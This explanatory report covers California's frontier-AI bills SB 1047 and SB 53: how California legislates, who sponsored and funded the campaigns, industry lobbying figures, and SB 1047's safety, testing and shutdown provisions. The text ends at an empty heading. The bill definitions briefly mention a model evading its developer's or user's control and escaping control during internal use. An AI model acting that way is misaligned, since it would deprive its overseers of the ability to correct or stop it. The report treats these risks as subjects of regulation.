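# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: what philanthropically backed campaigns for AI safety laws have won

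## How California makes laws and what the two bills were about

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties and legal liability on the developers of such models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that mostly requires developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

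Nonprofit groups, some of which received money from philanthropists worried about AI, proposed the bills and campaigned for them. The two bills are fairly good cases for studying what advocacy money can achieve in AI policy, because they had the same author and went to the same governor, but only one became law.

### The path of a bill

Only a legislator can introduce a bill in California, and that legislator is called the bill's author. Each member of the 40-seat Senate and the 80-seat Assembly may introduce only 35 bills in a two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. This limit makes each slot valuable to groups that want a bill introduced.

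The bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which deal with its subject. Staff write an analysis before the hearing, where the author presents the bill, supporters and opponents testify, and members vote to pass, amend or reject it. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee. That committee can ask for amendments and can place the bill on its "suspense file", a holding list that some bills never leave. In each chamber, the appropriations committee placed both AI bills on the suspense file and released them only with amendments.

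An ordinary bill needs 21 floor votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. After one chamber passes a bill, the other repeats the whole process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. A bill that fails this vote never reaches the governor. Wiener's bills both started in the Senate and came back from the Assembly with amendments.

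The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He normally has 12 days to decide, but most bills reach him at the end of the session, when he has about 30 days to consider roughly a thousand of them (CSQ, *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works*, 2022). In 2024, Newsom vetoed 189 of 1,206 bills, or 15.7 per cent, a little above the recent average.

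The Legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote of each chamber, which means 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. It rarely does, even when a bill first passed by that margin. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds, but the last successful override it could identify was in 1979, on a bill that barred banks from selling insurance. The Los Angeles Times, in *California Politics* (2021), reported 8,710 vetoes over four decades and no overrides. Attempts are also rare. When Republicans tried to override the veto of a bill on state parks in January 2012, the Democratic leader of the Senate told them that this was neither the bill nor the time (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor’s veto*, 2012).

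Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told CalMatters that legislators are reluctant to override vetoes because they want to protect themselves. A governor who loses an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted against him. Thad Kousser, another political scientist, added that legislators are sometimes happy to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not oppose themselves. Wiener, discussing his drug-pricing bill that Newsom had also vetoed, said that legislators should override vetoes occasionally, but that the custom in the Capitol was to "work things out ahead of time".

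SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the number needed to override a veto, and 15 members did not vote. In practice, a veto is final for the year, so a bill's sponsor needs to deal with the governor's objections before the bill reaches his desk.

### What a sponsor does

In California, the "sponsor" of a bill is the person or group that brought the idea or the wording to a legislator and then pushes for the bill's passage (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli 2023) tells lobbyists to expect to supplement the legislator's staff and to treat the bill as their responsibility. SB 1047 and SB 53 each had three sponsors, and two groups sponsored both.

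Sponsorship of this kind is common. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) examined California's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40 per cent of bills introduced, and more than 60 per cent of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Those shares imply that sponsored bills became law more than twice as often as unsponsored ones. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* similarly reports that 67 per cent of sponsored bills became law in 2013–14, compared with 43 per cent of all bills.

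It is less clear how much of that gap the sponsors caused. Kroeger compared bills that were alike on a number of measured traits, and sponsored bills were still more likely to pass. But groups presumably choose bills and authors with good prospects, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. The records are also incomplete. KQED reported that legislators name a bill's sponsor voluntarily and sometimes ask a politically awkward group to keep its distance. Lobbyists' quarterly filings list the bills they worked on but not what they did.

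### Charities, advocacy groups and lobbying

Two kinds of American nonprofit matter here, both named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction. In exchange, it may do only a little lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation offers no charitable deduction, but it can lobby without limit on legislation related to its purposes, even as its main activity. It may also do some election work, provided that this remains secondary.

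A charity can choose between two limits on its lobbying. The default rule, that lobbying must be an insubstantial part of its activity, is vague. The alternative is a fixed scale, which the IRS, the federal tax agency, sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the $500,000 after that, and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year may put $400,000 into lobbying, or 8 per cent, while one that spends $50 million may put in $1 million, or 2 per cent. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years can lose its tax exemption.

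The scale restricts large charities most, which is one reason to set up a (c)(4) next to a (c)(3). The charity does research and public education with tax-deductible donations, and the (c)(4) lobbies. *The Connection* (Schadler and Ratliff, 2024), a legal guide for nonprofits, describes how to run such pairs and keep their affairs separate. Federal rules also tax any lobbying expenditure by private foundations. A donor who wants to pay for lobbying on a bill generally does better to give to a (c)(4) from money that has earned no deduction.

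The main philanthropic funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy, has this structure itself. Its *Governance* page, written before it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, lists several bodies that award the grants it recommends. They include the Good Ventures Foundation, a (c)(3) public charity for pooled funds, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is a (c)(4).

Neither type of nonprofit generally has to name its donors in public. Groups on several sides of AI policy use the (c)(4) form, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises some of them, including safety advocates, because the form hides their donors. Any total for a campaign's spending is therefore likely to be too low.

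### Frontier models and severe harms

Both bills deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers as the model processes huge quantities of text and other data. The amount of arithmetic this takes is a rough measure of the size of the training effort. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication.

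Both bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 also had rules for computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26. SB 1047 added a second condition, a training cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

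Counting operations is attractive because a developer can know the number before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. But the count is a crude measure of danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year, noted that the most advanced models then had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold, and that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. The staff thought a 10^25 model might one day prove capable of great harm. They thought it equally possible that 10^26 models would turn out to be harmless, in which case the rule would overwhelm the regulator with needless paperwork.

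The June 2024 version of SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting autonomously, if the same act by a human would be a serious or violent felony. Finally, it covered other harms of similar severity.

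SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with one of the same classes of weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Loss of control was not a separate category in the earlier list.

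Most of what people complain about in AI falls outside both definitions. California has handled those matters in other laws, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 was willing to sign such bills. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 18 AI laws that the state enacted in 2024 alone, on subjects such as sexually explicit deepfakes, the use of performers' likenesses and AI in health care.

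### Timeline

The history starts with an intent bill, which states what the legislature intends to do and invites comment before the full text is written. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* announced the bill, which already covered safety testing, disclosure to the state and liability for foreseeable harm. Vote counts are from FastDemocracy's bill-tracking pages, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

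- **September 2023:** Wiener unveils SB 294, the intent bill.
- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **21 May 2024:** The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1.
- **28 August 2024:** The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047, 48–16.
- **29 August 2024:** The Senate concurs in the amendments, 30–9.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047; he then convenes a working group on frontier models.
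- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **28 May 2025:** The Senate passes SB 53, 37–0.
- **June 2025:** The governor's working group publishes its final report.
- **12 September 2025:** The Assembly passes an amended SB 53, 59–7.
- **13 September 2025:** The Senate concurs, 29–8.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **End of 2026:** SB 53 completes its first year; the state's first annual reports under it fall due on 1 January 2027.

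### What a test of the campaigns would have to show

A campaign's success has to be judged demand by demand, because a bill can become law after losing the provisions its sponsors cared about most. By the time SB 53 reached its final votes, it no longer required independent audits.

How much the campaign contributed depends on what would have happened without it. Sponsored bills in California usually become law, and the state was already passing AI laws at a good pace. Wiener was an experienced legislator who had carried the state's net neutrality law in 2018, and he might have written a bill on frontier models without the campaign. But the campaign for SB 1047 may deserve some of the credit for SB 53, even though SB 1047 was vetoed. The working group came after that veto, and SB 53 set out to put the group's recommendations into law. Useful evidence would show who drafted a provision, who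 asked for a change and when, and what similar legislatures did without the same groups.

A campaign could pass both of those tests and still have achieved little for safety. The Assembly committee's staff defended SB 1047 as a light burden, writing that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. That is a fair answer to companies worried about cost, but it also suggests that the assessments alone might have changed less than either side supposed. The same doubt applies to SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no standard for how well they must do it. SB 53 would improve safety only if it led developers to do something they would otherwise have skipped, or revealed a danger they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

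## Who sponsored the bills and how much each side spent

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three nonprofits as sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund began with a focus on catastrophic risks. Encode Justice first campaigned on the use of AI in criminal justice and surveillance, and Economic Security California Action was a progressive group that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster.

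### How Wiener came to the issue

Wiener took an interest in AI risk before the campaign had a lobbying organisation. In 2023 he attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. He got the idea for the bill there, according to a New York Times report quoted in Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The blog is sympathetic to the AI safety movement, and its account of the campaign comes mostly from anonymous supporters. Alexander also writes that a former girlfriend of his visited Wiener's office to explain AI risk to him, and heard a few months later that he was thinking hard about how to help.

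The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research charity directed by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. It is best known for a one-sentence statement, signed by several hundred AI experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said that CAIS created the separate Action Fund after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener", who wanted a group that could do more direct policy work. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, quotes the remark. The fund started in July 2023, two months before Wiener unveiled his intent bill. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby without the limits that apply to charities.

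By Calvin's account, Wiener approached CAIS at least as much as CAIS approached him. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, wrote that effective altruists had already influenced Wiener for years through their shared work on housing. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the world's worst problems. The two accounts are compatible, since a senator who already knew people in the movement would have known whom to ask.

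### What each sponsor wanted

CAIS and its Action Fund wanted binding rules on the most severe risks, and they turned to a state partly because federal policy looked easy to reverse. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported that CAIS and related groups worried that Donald Trump would undo the order if he won the election. Wiener similarly argued that a statute matters because any president can change an executive order. CAIS's main contribution was probably technical knowledge, much of it from Hendrycks, who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety.

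Encode Justice, now called Encode, brought young people into the campaign. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 while in high school in San José, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a critical profile. In 2024 it described itself as a mass movement of a thousand young people around the world. Ball credited the group with recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the campaign, though he thought most of them disliked AI in general and knew little about catastrophic risk.

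Economic Security California Action wanted the benefits of AI to reach more people. It came up with CalCompute, a state computing cluster on which academics and others could train useful models without raising venture capital. CalCompute has little to do with preventing mass-casualty events, and Astral Codex Ten speculated that someone had made "some kind of deal" to put both goals into one bill. The combined bill also offered something to people who cared more about economic fairness than about extinction.

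In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 53's sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, a newer AI safety group. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The third sponsor of SB 1047, the CAIS Action Fund, did not sponsor SB 53. Opponents had attacked it more than the other sponsors in 2024, but that may not be why it was absent. Like SB 1047, SB 53 included CalCompute.

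### The grants to the Center for AI Safety

Most of the argument about money in 2024 concerned CAIS and its largest known funder, Open Philanthropy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between November 2022 and October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS totaling $12,485,288.

The first and largest of the grants to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was $5,160,000 in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes CAIS's work as technical research and field-building, which means bringing more people into the subject. A grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 was for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on how well AI systems withstand deliberate attacks, and prizes for safety competitions at a machine-learning conference (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety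 — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*). The April 2023 grant, also for general support, was $4,025,729. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* adds advocacy to research and field-building in its description of CAIS's work.

The last of the four grants, made in October 2023, was for $1,866,559. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* says the grant would cover about a year of operations. An exit grant is a funder's parting payment, so Open Philanthropy had decided to stop its regular support about four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

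Only the February 2023 grant was tied to particular projects, and none of those projects involved legislation. The other $11.05 million was general support, which a charity can spend on any of its work, including a limited amount of lobbying, so it would be wrong to classify the whole sum as either research or lobbying money. If CAIS used the federal government's fixed scale, it could spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however much it raised.

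All four grants came before SB 1047, and three came before the intent bill. But the exit grant would have lasted until roughly the month of the veto, so Open Philanthropy was probably still paying some of CAIS's running costs during the campaign. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy paid to build the organisation that later created a sponsor of SB 1047, but there is no sign in these grants that it paid for the bill itself.

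### The Action Fund's own money

The Action Fund existed to influence policy, so its tax returns are more useful for measuring the campaign. In 2023 it raised $718,870, spent $139,139 and paid no lobbying fees, according to the return reproduced in Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*. It was still applying for tax-exempt status and hiring its first staff.

The fund's sums for 2024 were much larger. It received $3.53 million in contributions and spent $2.39 million, according to Siviq, another site that republishes tax returns. The spending included $501,237 in lobbying fees, $476,914 in legal fees, and $765,098 for services that the return does not break down. The fund had four employees, and Hendrycks served as its unpaid president for about five hours a week.

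CAIS needed a second organisation because the law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. Under the fixed scale, a charity that spent $2.39 million in a year could have spent about $270,000 of it on lobbying. The Action Fund spent nearly twice that on lobbying fees alone, and it could legally have spent much more.

How much of this went to California is unknown. The fund works on both federal and state policy, and it registered to lobby in Washington in September 2023. But SB 1047 is the only bill named in its 2024 return, so a good share presumably went to California. No California lobbying filing by the fund has been found, so its federal return is the best measure of what it spent.

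The fund also ended 2024 with net assets of $1.76 million, about three times what it had a year earlier. Unless much of that money arrived after the veto, a shortage of cash probably did not hold back its campaign.

The public copy of the CAIS Action Fund's tax return withholds its donors' names, as the law allows. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Moskovitz or anyone else could legally have given to it. Critics who assumed that the same people funded CAIS and its Action Fund may have been right, but the published grants don't show it, because all $12.5 million went to CAIS, the charity.

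### Encode's funders

Encode had a different and more varied set of backers. Its *Donate* page lists seven institutions, without amounts or dates. Two, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are established funders of AI safety work. The others, most of which support youth or technology causes more generally, are America's Promise Alliance, the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and the We Are Family Foundation. The list does not include Open Philanthropy or the Omidyar Network. InfluenceWatch reports that the Omidyar Network provided Encode's initial funding, so the list may not cover the group's whole history.

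Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. The policy addresses the suspicion that an AI company might pay an advocacy group to burden its rivals. It is less clear how the policy applies to money that passes through another funder. According to Semafor, Musk, who runs xAI, has given millions to the Future of Life Institute, which funded Encode and also supported SB 1047 itself.

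Calculating the total for the two campaigns would require the budgets of Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, and the share each spent on these bills. The sponsors of SB 1047 may have spent more or less on it than the Action Fund's $2.39 million, because that figure leaves out two of the bill's three sponsors and includes work in Washington.

### What companies and trade groups reported

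California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total lobbying spending every quarter. Technology companies appear far ahead in these reports. CalMatters (2024) found that Google reported more than $10.7 million for July to September 2024, the largest quarterly sum in a decade. That quarter included the last two months of SB 1047's passage and the governor's decision on the bill. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) gives figures for Amazon and Meta for the same quarter.

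CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), the best overview of 2025, puts political spending by AI and cryptocurrency companies in the state at more than $39 million. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports the trade groups' filings. One of those groups, the American Innovators Network, is a coalition of start-ups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

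The table lists lobbying only, and each figure covers everything the organisation lobbied on in the period.

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July–September 2024 | over $10.7 million | CalMatters |
| Amazon | July–September 2024 | over $918,000 | LAist |
| Meta | July–September 2024 | nearly $366,000 | LAist |
| OpenAI | 2024 | nearly $140,000 | CalMatters |
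| CAIS Action Fund (fees only, federal and state) | 2024 | $501,237 | Siviq |
| Meta | 2025 | at least $4.6 million | CalMatters |
| Google | 2025 | over $3.5 million | CalMatters |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2025 | $300,000 | CalMatters |
| Anthropic | 2025 | over $200,000 | CalMatters |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $155,000 | CalMatters |
| Chamber of Progress | January–June 2025 | nearly $200,000 | Lima-Strong |
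| TechNet | January–June 2025 | nearly $200,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | January–June 2025 | $60,000 | Lima-Strong |
| American Innovators Network | January–June 2025 | $40,000 | Lima-Strong |

Only Google and Meta reported spending millions of dollars on lobbying. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, first lobbied the state in 2024. It reported spending less than a third of what the CAIS Action Fund paid its lobbyists that year, though the fund's figure includes federal work. In 2025 Anthropic, which supported SB 53, reported spending more than OpenAI.

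### Why the totals mislead

Google's $10.7 million is the figure most likely to mislead, because nearly all of it went to two associations that ran television and social media advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for journalism. The Computer & Communications Industry Association received $7 million and the California Taxpayers Association $2.75 million. LAist reported that Google could have owed tens of millions of dollars a year under one of the bills. The other bill's author estimated that it would raise $500 million a year from the major platforms.

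Without those two payments, about $1 million is left, which had to cover the rest of Google's lobbying on more than 30 bills, as well as its lobbying of the governor's office and several agencies. Even if Google had spent all of it on SB 1047, that would be roughly a tenth of the headline figure. Wiener told LAist that Google's effort against his bill "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. He had no obvious reason to play down the opposition he had faced, so his account is fairly persuasive. CalMatters later wrote that Google had spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a journalism bill, which is accurate but doesn't show how unequally the money was split between the two.

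The same subtraction is impossible for most other companies, because their reports do not divide the quarterly total by bill. California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024) collects the filings that mention another AI bill, on public contracts, many of which also mention SB 1047. In the first quarter of 2024, Meta paid one lobbying firm $48,000 for work on 24 bills. Amazon paid its firm $34,500 in the second quarter for work on six bills and the same amount in the third for a slightly different set of six, which looks like a fixed retainer.

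IBM's filing comes closest to showing what a company spent on SB 1047 alone. IBM paid a firm $28,000 in the third quarter to lobby on three bills, and SB 1047 was the only one on which the firm lobbied the governor's office. The lists of bills in the filings are not wholly reliable either. TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, still listed SB 1047 in its report for January to March 2025, months after the veto, and its list of bills was the same as in its report for the previous summer.

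Most of the $39 million figure for 2025 was not lobbying. The lobbying sums that CalMatters gives for six companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, total about $9 million. Meta accounts for nearly $30 million of the $39 million, and it gave more than $25 million of that to 44 political committees. This included a $20 million transfer in July 2025 to a committee Meta had created to support candidates who want less AI regulation. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to a committee called California Leads, which still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year.

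That money was mainly for the 2026 elections, so it should not be counted as spending against SB 53. But it may have affected the bill, which was in the Assembly when Meta made the transfer. Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, told CalMatters that legislators see such a war chest and worry that a company will use it against them. Any such fear did not stop the bill, since only seven Assembly members voted against it. It might have made members more willing to accept amendments.

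Adding up the table would create further errors. Money that Google pays a trade association to run advertisements can be counted twice, once in Google's report and again in the association's. Anthropic's spending belongs with that of SB 53's supporters. The trade groups also worked on many other bills in 2025, including two on AI companions for children that were at least as contentious as SB 53.

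Lobbying reports also leave out campaign contributions and charitable donations made at an official's request. On 13 September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, Google gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, according to LAist. California calls a donation made at an official's request a "behested payment". In 2025 Meta made 34 of these, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators. A spokesperson for Newsom said such payments do not influence the governor's decisions. CalMatters found that Google made a $10,000 behested payment at Wiener's request in June 2025, while he was carrying SB 53.

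The companies could probably have outspent the sponsors many times over, but it is much harder to show that they did so on either bill. The only sum known for SB 1047 is about half a million dollars in lobbying fees from one sponsor, some of it for federal work. Several companies spent part of their general lobbying budgets on the bill, but how much is unknown. The spending gap on this bill may have been much smaller than the headlines suggest.

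### Who wrote SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 criticized its supporters' funding and their role in writing the bill. A Reason magazine article by the writer behind From the New World described AI safety as a movement with "hundreds of millions of dollars behind it" and named its backers as Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in 2022. Ball wrote that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it, and that CAIS and Hendrycks then "drafted the bill in all but name".

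The figure is about right. Open Philanthropy's two large general support grants, from November 2022 and April 2023, total $9.2 million, and all four grants total $12.5 million. The closest thing to a reply about the drafting is the Astral Codex Ten account, which relies on anonymous supporters rather than the sponsors themselves. It barely disputes the point. Alexander writes that the three co-sponsors provided much of the bill's detail and support, and he imagines that CAIS supplied badly needed technical expertise.

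This is the ordinary work of a bill's sponsor in Sacramento. The Action Fund's co-sponsorship was public, listed on its tax return and in the legislature's analysis. The technology industry sponsors bills under the same rules. Critics can object to the practice, but the objection would apply to a large part of California law.

"In all but name" also overstates CAIS's role in the bill as a whole. CalCompute came from Economic Security California Action. Semafor reported that Wiener was negotiating the text with venture capital firms by June 2024, and he later amended it in response to Anthropic. CAIS may well have written most of the early safety provisions, but the public evidence does not show who drafted which clause.

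After critics called Hendrycks's shares in an AI company a conflict of interest, he gave them away. Astral Codex Ten put their value at about $20 million. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter, told Pluribus News that the investors' opposition was in large part "dollar sign related" (*AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*). Venture capital firms stood to lose money if the bill slowed AI development, while Moskovitz and Tuna had no comparable stake in its passing, so self-interest is a less likely motive for the funders. This does not answer the separate complaint that a few rich people's worries received more attention than other people's.

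Ball himself attributed CAIS's influence less to money than the charge implies. He wrote that legislators looked to groups like CAIS for guidance "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". In Washington, by contrast, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had invited more than 150 people with competing views to a series of forums from the autumn of 2023. If Ball was right, the most useful thing the philanthropists paid for was an organisation with some expertise that was already there when a senator went looking for help. CAIS had lost that advantage by the end of August 2024, when more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against SB 1047 and Pluribus News reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

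## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan before training a model, test the model before using or releasing it, and hire an outside auditor every year. If a developer broke these rules and harm followed, California's attorney general could have sued for a share of what the model cost to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version that both chambers passed and sent to the governor. It differs a good deal from the bill Wiener introduced in February.

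### Which models the bill covered

The bill would have applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have made a reasonable estimate of the cost from average cloud prices when training began. Only computing would have counted, so a model that cost $80 million in computing and $60 million in salaries and data would not have been covered.

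The version that the Senate passed in May covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model whose training was large enough to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. The California Legislature's amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* of 5 June 2024 replaced this performance test with the $100 million cost condition.

That made it easier for a company to know whether the bill applied to it, but the price of computing tends to fall. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, could have changed the number of operations by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature might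 have to amend the law.

The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model created a new covered model, and took on a developer's duties, only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor would have mattered only if the price of computing fell by about two-thirds or the agency lowered the number of operations.

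The committee's staff doubted that the fine-tuning threshold was set at the right level. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore change a model's behaviour with fine-tuning far below the threshold, and the original developer would still be responsible for guarding against the result. The staff were not sure that any developer could guard against it.

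The final wording also contains what looks like a drafting error. The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and altered versions of the model. But the definition includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy that somebody altered for a few thousand dollars, the case that worried the staff. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, so the omission was probably unintended.

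### What counted as a critical harm

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", whose definition changed between the June version and the final one. In the final version, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. For harm that a model caused while acting with limited human oversight, the relevant crimes expanded from serious or violent felonies to any crime in the state's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The required scale of harm stayed the same, and the bill never defined "mass casualties".

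SB 1047 also would not have held a developer responsible for harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the words "ordinary person" were meant to keep this exception narrow. If a model combined obscure virology papers into usable instructions for a biological weapon, the harm would still count, even though every paper was public.

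Under another exclusion, a developer had not "materially enabled" a harm if a criminal modified its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. Calvin said the amendment only made explicit a rule of ordinary tort law, which governs compensation for injuries.

### Duties before training

Before training began, the developer would have had to adopt a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. It also had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

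In the protocol, the developer would have had to explain in detail how its tests accounted for changes other people could make to the model, such as removing its safeguards, fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. The developer would also have had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another dangerous one.

The developer would have had to follow its safety and security protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the protocol every year. It would also have had to publish a copy and send one to the attorney general. It could have blacked out passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could have demanded the full text.

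The bill would have separately required the developer to take reasonable measures against theft and misuse of the model, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. The main thing to protect was the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model.

Finally, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model, altered or not, that the developer controlled. The bill left the conditions for a shutdown to be set in the protocol, though the developer had to consider whether switching the model off would disrupt critical infrastructure.

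Open-source developers, who publish their weights for others to download, feared that they would have to build a kill switch into every copy. The final definition of "full shutdown" did not require this, since it covered only copies under the developer's control. That concession meant a full shutdown would not have helped against a dangerous model whose weights were already public.

### Duties before use or release

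After training the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make sure people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model.

These duties would have applied before public release, and before any use of the model other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. For example, a company would have had to do the assessment before its own engineers could use a new model to write software. This matters because a model can do damage, or escape its developer's control, while it is used only inside the company.

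The bill would also have banned developers from using a covered model in this way, or making it available to others, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not specify how probable the harm had to be or name a test that a model must pass. The section-by-section summary defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives engineers little guidance. In practice, state guidance, industry habits and eventually the courts would have settled the meaning.

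Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk of their own models, without needing an official's approval before release. Within 30 days of first using or releasing a model, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to cover the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the chance that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer would have had to file a new statement every year while the model remained in use.

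### Audits and incident reports

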